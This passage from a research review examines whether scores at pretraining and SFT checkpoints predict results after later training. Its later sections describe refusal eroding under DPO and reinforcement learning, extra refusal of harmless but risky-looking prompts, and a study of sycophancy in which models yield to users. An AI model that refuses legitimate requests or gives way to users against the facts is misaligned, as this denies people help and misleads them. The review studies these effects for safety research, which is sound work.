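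Despite these reversals, the published scores from the two stages have a positive rank correlation, about 0.4 for the 12 versions and 0.5 for eight versions of a larger model. Nearly all the scores are multiples of 1.25 points, which suggests a test of about 80 puzzles and a standard error of about 5 points, so some of the smaller changes in rank may be noise.

The researchers also report that pass@128 did not reliably preserve the ranking, which seems to contradict the results for pass@64. But this evidence is weak. For ordinary SFT, they list a pass@8 of 27.5 percent and a pass@128 of 20.0 percent. More attempts at the same problems cannot lower the chance of at least one success, so the two figures must come from different samples or tests.

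### Stronger starts that stayed ahead

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, found that better SFT models remained better after reinforcement learning. They built seven SFT datasets, ranging from 36,000 to 2.2 million examples, for a model with 7 billion parameters. They then ran the same reinforcement learning on maths from three starting points: the models trained on the fifth and seventh datasets, and a model DeepSeek had trained from the same base.

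On the AIME 2024 maths competition, the model trained on the largest dataset led the one trained on the fifth dataset by 6.6 points before reinforcement learning and by 1.6 points after it. Sampling of answers alone gives a score on this test a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so the remaining lead could be chance. A 5.5-point lead in coding also shrank to 1.6 points. On AIME 2025, however, the model trained on the largest dataset kept a substantial lead over the DeepSeek model. The experiment compared only three starting models, so it can't rule out that rankings reverse in other cases. But when reinforcement learning narrows the gaps this much, choosing the wrong starting model lowers the final score only slightly.

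Sampling temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are during reinforcement learning, also mattered. When training started from the same SFT model, AIME 2024 scores after one main stage were 64.6 percent at a temperature of 0.6, 67.6 percent at 0.85, and 65.3 percent at 1.0. Liu and colleagues recommend a temperature that keeps entropy around 0.3. They measured entropy during training, while Aphale and Liu measured it before the model had written any of its answer, so the two teams' cutoffs aren't interchangeable.

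In the same study, the ranking of two checkpoints reversed after the second stage of reinforcement learning, so a developer who chose between them by their earlier scores would have discarded the better starting point. The first stage capped answers at 8,000 tokens and lowered the AIME 2025 score from 48.4 to 44.6. The second allowed 16,000 tokens and raised it to 56.7. When the team skipped the first stage, the second reached only 51.8. The first stage had shortened answers from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and the researchers suspect that this more compact reasoning helped the model use the larger budget better.

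### When longer SFT keeps helping

*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025) found that longer SFT helped up to a point and did no harm after that. The researchers invented thousands of biographies and taught a model with 1.5 billion weights two separate skills: recalling facts from its training and using new facts given in the prompt. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on questions that required both.

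Reinforcement learning runs started from SFT checkpoints at 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 steps. Final accuracy rose sharply between the 1,000-step and 2,000-step checkpoints and peaked at about 3,000 steps. By 4,000 steps the model had nearly memorised its training data and its entropy had fallen by almost half, yet after reinforcement learning it did about as well as the 3,000-step checkpoint. This is evidence that neither memorisation nor low entropy is a sufficient reason to reject a checkpoint.

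What the model learned in SFT mattered more than how well it did on the combined questions before RL. The next table compares a model trained on the two separate skills with one trained directly on combined questions. "Familiar" questions follow patterns that appeared in training, while "new" questions involve a type of relationship that did not appear in any training question.

| SFT data | Familiar, before RL | Familiar, after RL | New, before RL | New, after RL |
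|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate skills | 26.8 | 82.0 | 22.4 | 50.5 |
| Combined questions | 71.9 | 79.3 | 26.1 | 33.1 |

Before reinforcement learning, the model trained on combined questions led by 45 points on familiar questions and was slightly ahead on new ones. Afterward, it was slightly behind on familiar questions and far behind on new ones, where it averaged 31.5 percent over three training runs, compared with 48.8 percent for the other model. The difference on new questions is unlikely to be chance. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, direct training kept its lead on familiar questions, 83.8 to 74.9, but was behind on new ones from the start.

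### Which conditions separate the two patterns

A higher SFT score is more likely to persist after reinforcement learning when it comes from a wider range of problems and solutions. It is less reliable when it comes from many repetitions of the same examples, unusually easy examples, or training on the test's question patterns. Some repetition can be harmless, though. Liu and colleagues found that SFT scores improved for five or six epochs on their large datasets, and the resulting model was still a strong starting point for reinforcement learning.

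The model must also keep producing a mixture of right and wrong answers. This depends on the checkpoint and on settings the developer controls, such as sampling temperature, group size and problem difficulty. A developer can sample eight answers per prompt from each candidate checkpoint, using a few hundred of the actual training prompts, and count the prompts that get both right and wrong answers. This measures the available signal more directly than average pass@1 does. This check would not have caught the Qwen failure, which began only after training had started, so a short trial of reinforcement learning may still be necessary.

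Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time across the same models and tasks. The teams used different base models, examples, rewards and training lengths, and any of these differences could explain some of the disagreement.

All of them also measured capability at maths, code, puzzles, answering factual questions or following instructions. None tested whether the SFT checkpoint with the best refusal, sycophancy or honesty score produced the best-behaved model after reinforcement learning. The predictors may not carry over to these behaviours. Pass@64 works for maths because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers and can make rare ones common. Training on maths doesn't reward refusing harmful requests, and it may weaken refusal. A best-of-64 score would also be a poor safety test, since a model that refuses once and complies 63 times would get a perfect score. For refusal, the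 chance of at least one harmful answer in 64 attempts would be more informative, but these experiments don't show whether it predicts behaviour after reinforcement learning.

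## From pretraining to fine-tuning

The SFT checkpoints in those experiments all started from a base model, which developers also have to choose. They usually choose it by its loss on held-out text or its benchmark scores, but Fan and colleagues found that these carry over only partly to the fine-tuned model. A base score measures the model before fine-tuning changes its weights, and two base models with equal scores can respond very differently to that training. One may forget more of what it knew or learn less from the same examples.

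### More pretraining, worse results

The best-known case is OLMo-1B, an early Olmo model with about a billion weights. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned checkpoints from its pretraining run on Anthropic-HH, a dataset of conversations meant to teach helpful and harmless behaviour. They tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint and averaged three fine-tuning runs. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the 3-trillion-token checkpoint scored up to 3 percent lower than the 2.3-trillion-token one on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, and about 2 percent lower on ARC's science questions. Overall, it did no better than a checkpoint with half as much pretraining.

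Springer and colleagues call this *catastrophic overtraining*. When they taught the model to answer questions about images, however, scores on the image tasks kept rising with longer pretraining, but the model also lost more of its ability on text. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the loss was larger than the gain from the extra pretraining.

The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so the later ones had trained on more tokens and also at a lower learning rate. The lower rate can by itself make a model harder to fine-tune.

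### Growing sensitivity

To remove that complication, the researchers trained small models from scratch, with 15 to 90 million weights, on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, and let the learning rate fall to zero in every run. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights and measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Models with longer pretraining started from a lower perplexity, but the same noise raised it by more. As pretraining increased, perplexity after the noise fell at first, because the better start outweighed the extra damage, and then rose. With stronger noise, the rise began after less pretraining.

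Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. But developers tune the learning rate, and a model with long pretraining might need a lower one. When the researchers tuned the rate for each of their 30-million-weight models, long pretraining eventually worsened results on the fine-tuning task itself in two of six cases, and on ordinary web text in four. The outcome depends on how the best learning rate changes as pretraining gets longer. If it falls quickly, the smaller updates cancel the model's greater sensitivity, but if it stays the same, performance suffers on both the new task and the old abilities.

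Springer and colleagues also analysed a network simple enough to solve with algebra. It is the product of two *d* × *d* matrices and learns to reproduce a fixed linear map. Such a network learns the map's features one at a time, strongest first.

1. A feature of strength *s* adds *s*² to the pretraining loss until the network learns it.
2. Noise of variance γ² in every weight disturbs the features that the network has learned, and each one adds 2*d*γ²*s* to the loss.
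3. Learning one more feature therefore changes the loss of the noisy network by 2*d*γ²*s* − *s*², or (2*d*γ² − *s*)*s*.

More pretraining helps as long as the next feature is stronger than 2*d*γ². If *d* is 100 and γ is 0.05, the threshold is 0.5. Learning a feature of strength 0.8 removes 0.64 from the loss and adds 0.40, so the loss falls overall. Learning a feature of strength 0.3 removes 0.09 and adds 0.15, so the loss rises. Since pretraining learns stronger features first, once one feature falls below the threshold, all later ones also increase the loss.

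The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning, although fine-tuning is less random than noise. Suppose the new task uses the same features with different strengths, *f* in place of *s*. Fine-tuning moves each learned feature to its new strength and leaves the unlearned ones at zero. A learned feature then contributes (*f* − *s*)² to the pretraining loss and an unlearned one contributes *s*², so if *f* is more than twice *s*, the pretraining loss would be lower had the network never learned the feature. Penalising large changes during fine-tuning delays the turning point, but the network learns the new task less well.

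This explains only forgetting. The same network always does better on the new task when it has learned more features, so the algebra doesn't explain why OLMo-1B became worse at following instructions. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) presents a contrasting theory, in which more pretraining data improves the later stages and makes SFT less vulnerable to wrong labels in its examples.

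### Replications and limits

Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, found the same growing sensitivity in models of 20 to 150 million weights. This is a replication, though hardly an independent one, because three of its five authors also wrote the original paper. It does add a more precise account of the cause:

forgetting ≈ ½ × (distance the weights move)² × curvature

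Curvature measures how steeply the pretraining loss rises as the weights move away from where pretraining left them. The lower the curvature, the further the weights can move before that loss rises much. Base benchmarks don't capture this because they only measure how well the model performs at its current weights.

The researchers tested this with *sharpness-aware minimization*, a training method that steers the weights toward flat regions of the loss. Each step shifts the weights slightly in the direction that most increases the loss, computes the correction there, and applies it to the original weights. In a 60-million-weight model pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after sharpness-aware pretraining, with equal performance on code. Before fine-tuning, the sharpness-aware models had a similar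 or slightly worse loss. When the researchers applied the method only during a 50-billion-token mid-training phase of OLMo-2-1B, fine-tuning on maths caused 31 percent less forgetting.

There is less evidence that overtraining harms larger models. Springer and colleagues saw no harm in OLMo-7B when it was trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per weight, whereas OLMo-1B got worse beyond about 2,500. If the threshold is proportional to model size, a 7-billion-weight model would reach it at roughly 17 trillion tokens, about three times as many as were used to pretrain the smaller Olmo 3 model.

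*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) reports a milder result on the same Anthropic-HH data. After SFT, chat models built from later checkpoints won close to 50 percent of comparisons with the one built from the final checkpoint, so the last part of pretraining had little effect on chat quality. Loss on held-out Anthropic-HH conversations kept falling with longer pretraining, while loss on a different chat dataset levelled off or rose slightly. Longer pretraining also made the model's behaviour depend more on which of two SFT datasets it was trained on. This could help or hurt alignment, since such a model would learn more readily from both good and bad examples.

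Ordinary overfitting is a separate problem with similar symptoms. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) describes robot controllers whose later checkpoints fit the training examples more closely but had lower pass@k at large *k*. An earlier checkpoint with higher pass@k reached a higher success rate after reinforcement learning than the final checkpoint did.

### Lowering the learning rate

Most developers reduce the learning rate towards the end of pretraining. Smaller steps let the weights settle, which lowers the loss, but the weights also tend to end up in a narrower region of the loss surface. Watts and colleagues varied how much of pretraining the reduction took up. The base model's loss was lowest when the reduction covered the last 20 percent, but the best compromise between learning and forgetting came at 5 percent, the shortest they tried. Higher peak learning rates also improved this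 compromise, even where they made the base model worse.

Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, went further and left out learning rate decay. They trained models with 1 and 8 billion weights under several schedules, tried a wide range of SFT learning rates for each, and compared the constant schedule with the best decaying schedule at each stage.

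| Experiment | Constant rate, before SFT | Constant rate, after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion weights | −1.7 | +0.3 |
| 8 billion weights | −0.8 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, with mid-training | −0.1 | +0.8 |
| 8 billion, with mid-training | −2.1 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens | −1.5 | +0.7 |
| 1 billion, 2 trillion tokens, with mid-training | −0.3 | +1.4 |

The figures are differences in average benchmark score, in points. The gains after SFT are small, but the constant schedule ranked first after SFT in all six experiments. It never ranked first before SFT, so a developer who chose by comparing the base models would have rejected it every time.

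The models with a decaying rate ended in regions two to three times as sharp. Among the 1-billion-weight models, sharpness had a correlation of −0.71 with the score after SFT. This is weak evidence that curvature is the cause, since it comes from only seven schedules and the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.95 to 0.09. The experiments of Watts and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they changed the curvature deliberately.

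Within a single run, a checkpoint saved just before the learning rate falls will usually score worse than one saved at the end, but it may still be the better one to fine-tune.

### Weight decay

*Weight decay* has a similar name but a different effect. At each step, it shrinks every weight by a fraction equal to the learning rate times a setting that developers usually leave at 0.1. With a learning rate of 0.0003, each weight loses 0.003 percent per step. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with different values of this setting, fine-tuned them, and looked for the best value at each stage. The last column gives the best average over six reasoning tasks.

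| Model | Tokens per weight | Best value for base loss | Best value after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 0.5 billion weights | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama 2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

So more weight decay helps later training, up to a point, while more learning-rate decay hurts it. The last row is the most relevant to released models, which usually train for well over 100 tokens per weight. There the default setting gave the lowest base loss, and tripling it gave a worse base model that fine-tuned better. (Very large values, such as 10, can badly damage the base model.)

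Watts and colleagues mostly measured how much each model forgot, whereas Han and colleagues measured how well it learned the new task. The results from Han and colleagues therefore point to a second way a base score can be misleading. They suggest that weight decay keeps the model's internal representations simpler and reduces overfitting, which would make the model easier to adapt. One of their twelve fine-tuning tasks was safety training, scored by the harmfulness of the model's replies, and they report that higher weight decay helped there too. This is one of the few experiments at this stage that are relevant to alignment.

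### Solution density

Random noise can also reveal how much room a model has to improve. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, define *solution density* as the chance that a small random change to the weights raises a model's score on a task by at least a chosen margin *m*:

δ(*m*) = probability that *s*(θ + ε) ≥ *s*(θ) + *m*

Here θ is the weights, *s* is the score, and ε is normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 0.001 in the reported measurements. If 20 of 1,000 randomly altered copies of a model score at least 5 points higher than the original, the original's density at a margin of 5 points is 0.02.

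Density rose steadily with size in Qwen2.5 models from half a billion to 32 billion weights, and it was high enough for random guessing to work as a training method. Gan and Isola generated thousands of randomly altered copies of a model, kept the 50 that scored best and had them vote on each answer. For the same training compute, this mostly matched or beat methods such as GRPO. Part of the gain came from better answer formatting, and voting over 50 answers has an advantage over relying on a single answer.

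Springer and colleagues added the same kind of noise but measured how much it worsened the prediction of ordinary text on average, while solution density counts the altered copies that happen to do better on a particular task. A model can have both high average damage and high solution density. Gan and Isola found that the altered copies were better at one task and worse at others, so a high density for maths does not guarantee that the model will keep its other abilities.

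Density is hard to interpret as a score for choosing checkpoints because it measures improvement over the model's own score. A low density can mean that a model is hard to improve or that it already does the task well and has little left to learn. In a small experiment with curves in place of text, a network pretrained only on straight lines predicted them almost perfectly, and random changes could not improve it. Setting one target score for all candidates would remove this ambiguity, but it would also make density depend more on the base score it was supposed to supplement. Gan and Isola compared models of different sizes, not checkpoints from one run, so their results don't show whether density could rank candidates for SFT.

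### Data that pays off later

A base model's scores can also understate the value of its training data. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) compares models that had different reasoning examples mixed into their pretraining data and then went through the same SFT.

| Reasoning data in pretraining | Maths after SFT | Science after SFT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 35.8 |
| A small set of long, high-quality solutions | 50.5 | 40.0 |
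| A large, diverse set | 60.8 | 50.7 |
| Both | 64.7 | 53.7 |

Adding the small set to the large one made little difference to the base model, but after SFT it raised scores by 3.9 points in maths and 3.1 in science. A developer who compared the two mixtures before SFT would have had no reason to choose the better one. However, the SFT stage used the same small set, so the later gain may come from training on similar examples twice, and a different SFT dataset might not produce it.

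This fits the explanation in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that SFT causes forgetting when its examples pull the weights in a different direction from the pretraining text. Training on specialised data between the two stages narrows the gap, and in models trained from scratch it reduced forgetting and improved results on the later task. In the linear network, this would mean bringing *s* closer to *f* before fine-tuning starts. Very little data may change how a model responds to later training, since Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, found such an effect from the last 500 million tokens.

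### When a base score is enough

Most of the reversals above involve differences of a point or two. Candidates that are far apart on the base score usually keep their order after fine-tuning. If base and final scores are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.59, two candidates half a standard deviation apart on the base score keep their order 60 percent of the time. This rises to 85 percent at two standard deviations and 94 percent at three.

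The results of Yano and colleagues show the same thing. Without mid-training, their seven 8-billion-parameter models differed by at most 2.3 points before SFT, and those scores had almost zero correlation with the scores after it. With mid-training, eight such models differed by up to 10.1 points, and the correlation was 0.77. The second set of tests also had more tasks in common before and after SFT, which probably raised the correlation. Even so, the model with the highest score before SFT finished fourth after it, 2.5 points behind the best and 2.7 points ahead of the worst.

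Very different models are even easier to rank before fine-tuning. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) gave three base models identical SFT on 16.8 billion tokens and tested them on repairing real software bugs. They scored 28.5, 53.1 and 61.2 percent, the same order as in three separate tests of the base models. On one of those tests, a pass@32 measure, the base models had scored 13.1, 34.6 and 46.9. Three models fall into the right order by chance one time in six, but gaps this wide make a reversal unlikely. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) likewise found that among models of the same size, those with stronger pretraining stayed ahead after SFT on puzzles that require a sequence of moves against an opponent.

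A comparison after SFT can also hold under settings other than those used to make it. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) varied the optimizer, the algorithm that computes each update to the weights, in both pretraining and SFT of models with 1.2 billion weights. The effects of the two choices were mostly additive, so a pretraining optimizer that gave better results with one SFT optimizer would usually do so with another.

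How developers test a base model can matter as much as which test they choose. *No Second Run* (2026) follows the pretraining of a 30-billion-parameter model that uses about 3 billion parameters per token. The same benchmark gave very different scores depending on whether the model saw worked examples first, answered without them, or only had to assign probabilities to given answers. On a coding benchmark, the ranking of these methods by score changed between checkpoints, so part of an apparent difference in quality may come from the test format.

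*No Second Run* also reports that for most models, scores rise roughly with the logarithm of the amount of post-training data. Each doubling adds about the same number of points, but that number differs between models. Suppose one checkpoint scores 40 after a small amount of SFT and gains 3 points per doubling, while another scores 37 and gains 4. Their scores are equal after three doublings, so the first is better for a developer with less than eight times the initial data, and the second is better for one with more.

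## Refusal that later training wears away

The fine-tuning experiments mostly measured abilities that developers wanted the next stage to improve. But SFT often teaches models to refuse, and later stages that train for helpfulness or correct answers can reduce refusal as a side effect. A developer who chooses an SFT checkpoint for its refusal rate therefore needs to know how much of that refusal will remain after those stages.

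### Six similar checkpoints

Lu and colleagues tested whether checkpoints that behave alike after SFT also lose refusal at the same rate. They took an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint pretrained on 49 billion tokens and trained six branches from it, each on 500 million more tokens from a single source: ordinary web text, web text with a different filter, maths pages, synthetic educational text, prose about how AI systems should behave, or safety text. The safety text contained harmful requests, unsafe draft answers and critiques of them. All six branches then went through the same SFT, which included examples of refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 general preference pairs. The main comparisons used three seeds.

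The researchers define *refusal erosion* as the drop in a checkpoint's refusal rate during a later stage, and *protection* as the erosion that a branch avoids compared with the web-text branch:

erosion = refusal rate after SFT − refusal rate after the later stage

protection = erosion of the web branch − erosion of this branch

After SFT, the web branch refused 89.5 percent of harmful requests and the safety branch refused 88.2 percent. The two branches were also within about a point of each other on general ability and instruction following. DPO then reduced refusal by the following amounts, in percentage points.

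| Harmful prompts | Web branch lost | Safety branch lost | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe prompts only) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web branch ended at about 57 percent and the safety branch at about 64. A developer who chose the branch with the higher SFT score would have ended about 7 points lower.

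The six branches may have differed slightly after SFT. None differed significantly from the safety branch, but three seeds are too few to detect small differences, and a joint test of all six just reaches significance at the 5 percent level (*F* = 3.3). This doesn't undermine the main comparison, because the safety branch started slightly behind the web branch. In a check on one seed, DPO moved the weights of both branches equally far, so the safety branch didn't keep its refusal by learning less.

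### What protected refusal

Reinforcement learning gave the same pattern. Lu and colleagues used GRPO to train both branches on two arithmetic tasks unrelated to harmful requests, and the branches learned each task equally well. On the first, finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, both reached about 59 percent accuracy, but the web branch lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety branch lost 6.1. On the second, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5 points.

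Three of the other four sources gave little or no protection. Maths pages and the differently filtered web text did not help. Prose about how AI should behave helped slightly on two tests and hurt on the third, although it contained more explicit refusal phrases than the safety text. The fourth source, synthetic educational text, protected refusal well on XSTest but only weakly on AdvBench, and its final average was not significantly different from the safety branch's. It is unclear why educational text helps.

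The order of the data mattered too. The researchers trained two further branches on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. DPO then lowered refusal by an average of 20.9 points when the safety text came last and 35.9 points when it came first, so the later web text had apparently cancelled the safety text's protection.

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) instead varied when safety data was introduced. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens, adding safety data from the start, from 20 percent of the way through or from 60 percent, and continuing until the end. Under ordinary sampling, starting at 20 or 60 percent gave the safest models after instruction tuning. The differences were clearest after further fine-tuning on harmless maths problems, when starting at 20 percent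 was best. This is compatible with the order experiment, because all three models were still being trained on safety data when pretraining ended.

Lu and colleagues repeated the main comparison on Pythia-1B, a model from another family. DPO lowered the refusal rate by 25.3 points in the web branch and 10.5 points in the safety branch. The starting rates were less well matched, at 84.3 percent for the web branch and 79.6 percent for the safety branch. This made the inversion larger, since the safety branch started almost 5 points behind and ended 10 points ahead.

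### How far the result reaches

The protection shrank when the same 500 million tokens of safety text followed a longer pretraining run. On the full set of prompts, it was 9.1 points when the safety text amounted to about 1 percent of earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1 percent, and about 0.5 points at 0.0125 percent. The 3.0-point result varied so much between seeds that the true effect could be zero. One percent of the smaller Olmo 3 model's pretraining would be 59 billion tokens, and its mid-training stage used 100 billion, so the choice of mid-training data could plausibly have a similar effect. However, these experiments tested only models with about a billion weights.

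The protected OLMo branch also refused harmless requests more often. In a separate check, it had 13.5 points of protection on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless or borderline prompts that look risky, compared with 3.1 to 13.2 points on four sets of harmful prompts. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse rather than a better ability to recognise harm. But in Pythia, the two branches refused OR-Bench-Hard prompts equally often, so the extra over-refusal isn't inevitable.

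A model that refuses less also doesn't necessarily do more harm. The main test counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I cannot" near the beginning. WildGuard, a trained classifier, gave the same refusal label for 97 to 99 percent of replies. But its labels for harmful replies showed at most a weak difference between the branches. Small models may often fail to give useful help with a harmful request even when they don't refuse it.

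The full-scale Olmo pipeline shows why a loss of refusal in later training can be an improvement. Ettinger and colleagues report these percentages for Olmo 3.1 Instruct, which has 32 billion parameters.

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful WildJailbreak requests refused | 83.5 | 51.5 | 60.5 |
| Benign WildJailbreak requests answered | 86.9 | 99.6 | 98.8 |
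| Safe replies on HarmBench | 90.5 | 93.9 | 96.0 |

DPO lowered the refusal rate on harmful WildJailbreak requests by 32 percentage points, but it also lowered the rate on benign ones from 13.1 to 0.4 percent, and the model became safer on HarmBench. A lower refusal rate on one test therefore does not show that a model has become less safe overall.

### Does reinforcement learning preserve safety?

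*Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) is more optimistic about reinforcement learning. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after training on maths or code. The share of harmful replies fell by 3 points on average after reinforcement learning, but rose by 25 points after SFT.

That average combines very different starting models. On the largest test, with 1,000 harmful prompts, reinforcement learning lowered a maths model's rate of harmful replies from 63 percent to 53 percent in one version and 38 percent in another. It raised the 32-billion-weight assistant's rate from 10 percent to 16 percent, though that rate hardly changed on four smaller tests. A model that already answers most harmful requests has little refusal to lose, so the assistant's figures are more relevant to choosing SFT checkpoints. Reinforcement learning still did much less damage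 to the assistant than SFT, which raised the rate to 28 percent in one version and 50 percent in another.

Their theory resembles the breeder's correlated response. For a given prompt, suppose that each way of answering has a success rate *g* and a safety rate *s*. Ideal reinforcement learning multiplies its probability by a weight *w* = exp(*g*/β), where a larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The average safety rate changes by

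change in safety = covariance of *s* and *w* ÷ average of *w*

In the theory, if safety and success are unrelated, their covariance is zero and safety doesn't change. But the theory treats each prompt separately, whereas real training changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so learning arithmetic can affect replies to harmful requests, as it did in the experiments by Lu and colleagues.

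### The same problem with capabilities

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, studied how well models retain capabilities. They trained models with 135 million and one billion weights in three stages, first on general web text, then on a target dataset such as writing about music, and finally on unrelated data such as chemistry text. For some models, they also mixed some or all of the target data into the first stage. They measured loss on held-out target data after the second stage (*immediate loss*) and again after the third (*retained loss*).

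When the small models trained on music until they stopped improving, their immediate loss was nearly the same however much music they had seen in pretraining. After the chemistry stage, though, those that had seen more had a lower retained loss. The researchers then fixed the total amount of music data. Saving all of it for the second stage gave the best immediate loss, but moving some into pretraining gave the best retained loss, so a developer who selected on immediate loss would have chosen the model that forgot more.

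Early exposure also helped in most of the experiments on models with a billion weights. The exception was the instruction dataset FLAN, where it did not noticeably improve the trade-off between keeping the old skill and learning the new one, though it did with the more recent Tulu 3 dataset.

Feng and colleagues explain the effect with a two-layer linear network like the one Springer and colleagues used. Some features matter only for the target data. If pretraining never includes such data, these features stay at zero, and the second stage has to adjust features that other tasks also use. The third stage then overwrites those adjustments. If pretraining does include the target data, the network learns the features specific to it, and later training on data that never activates them leaves them unchanged.

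This mechanism is plausible, but the formal proof requires two assumptions that contradict each other. The first is that the special features, of strength β, can outweigh the shared features in the mixed data. The second is that the shared features have strength greater than 2β in the target data. If the target data make up a share α of the mixture, the special features have strength αβ in the mixture and the shared features more than 2αβ, so the special features cannot outweigh the shared ones.

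All of these outcomes are capabilities, measured as loss on music, chemistry, instruction or web text. Tulu 3 includes some safety examples, but the researchers scored the dataset as a whole and did not measure refusal. Their results support the claim that similar models can forget at different rates, but the evidence that this applies to refusal comes from Lu and colleagues.

### Level and resistance

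A post-SFT refusal rate measures the *level* of a behaviour. It does not measure the behaviour's *resistance*, meaning how little of it later training removes. The final rate depends on both:

final refusal = level − erosion

Let σ_L and σ_E be the standard deviations of level and erosion across candidates, and *r* the correlation between the two. The underlying correlation between post-SFT refusal and final refusal is then

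ρ = (σ_L − *r*σ_E) ÷ √(σ_L² + σ_E² − 2*r*σ_Lσ_E)

Suppose the standard deviation across candidates is 1 point for level and 4 points for erosion. If level and erosion are unrelated, ρ is only 0.24, even with a perfect refusal test. If candidates that refuse more also lose more of their refusal, ρ is lower still, and it becomes negative once their correlation *r* exceeds σ_L/σ_E, here 0.25. Such a correlation could arise when some candidates score well by refusing anything suspicious and the next stage trains them to be more helpful.

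Post-SFT refusal is therefore a useful proxy when candidates' refusal rates differ widely, but a poor one for choosing among those that refuse about equally often.

Checkpoints with similar harmfulness scores can differ greatly in how well their refusals survive later training. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes models trained for safety with the help of probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Two of these checkpoints initially looked slightly safer than Llama 3 8B Instruct, a standard released assistant, with harmfulness scores of 0.09 and 0.08 on 40 harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, they scored 0.83 and 0.91, while Llama stayed at 0.12 after the same fine-tuning.

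Whether refusal survives also depends on what the later training contains. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school maths problems substantially weakened refusal in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a close relative of the model whose refusal had survived training on harmless conversations. The models and tests differ, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they are a reason not to assume that a checkpoint that keeps refusing after one kind of training will do so after another.

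### Measuring resistance

A developer can measure resistance by giving every candidate the same further training and comparing what it removes.

1. Score each candidate on harmful prompts and on harmless prompts that look risky.
2. Train all candidates on the same data, as close as possible to the real next stage, with at least two seeds each.
3. Check that they learned the new task equally well, since a candidate may keep its refusal just because it learned less. If they didn't, repeat the training at several learning rates and compare candidates at equal performance on the new task.
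4. Score the same prompts again at several points during training, and calculate the change on each kind of prompt.

Measuring refusal at several points during later training shows whether a candidate checkpoint keeps it or only loses it more slowly. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) extended some fine-tuning runs from 300 to 1,000 steps for this reason. In one of the billion-parameter experiments by Feng and colleagues, the ranking of the training methods was visible after 6 percent of the final stage and lasted to the end, but refusal may behave differently.

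Erosion is the difference between two scores, so it is noisier than either. If refusal falls from 88 to 60 percent on separate sets of 500 prompts, the standard error is about 2.6 points for the estimated drop and about 3.7 points for the gap between two candidates' drops. Using the same prompts before and after usually reduces this noise. But a lucky score after SFT raises both the measured level and the measured erosion, which makes strong candidates look fragile. To find out whether level and erosion are really related, the developer should measure the level on a separate set of prompts.

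Percentage points can also mislead near the top of the scale. A fall in refusal from 99 to 97 percent triples the share of harmful requests that the model doesn't refuse, while a fall from 60 to 58 percent raises that share by only 5 percent. When candidates start at different refusal rates, comparing the odds of refusal before and after training avoids treating these two losses as equal.

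## Sycophancy, values and toxicity across training stages

Refusal after SFT poorly predicts final refusal when the candidate checkpoints have similar scores at that stage. Other alignment traits vary in how well early measurements predict them, with some carrying over from the base model quite well and others hardly at all. For toxicity, there is evidence that a better early score can predict a worse final one.

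### How much a model yields

Sycophancy has been measured in the most detail. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) measured it at 741 checkpoints, 504 of them from pretraining. The checkpoints belong to 30 lineages, each a training path that ends in a released model.

In each trial, the model reads a short first-person story, such as one about putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy, and has to judge whether the action was wrong or acceptable. The researchers write the model's first answer so that every checkpoint starts from the same one, and they run each story with both possible answers. The user then states an opinion, asks something like "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second answer.

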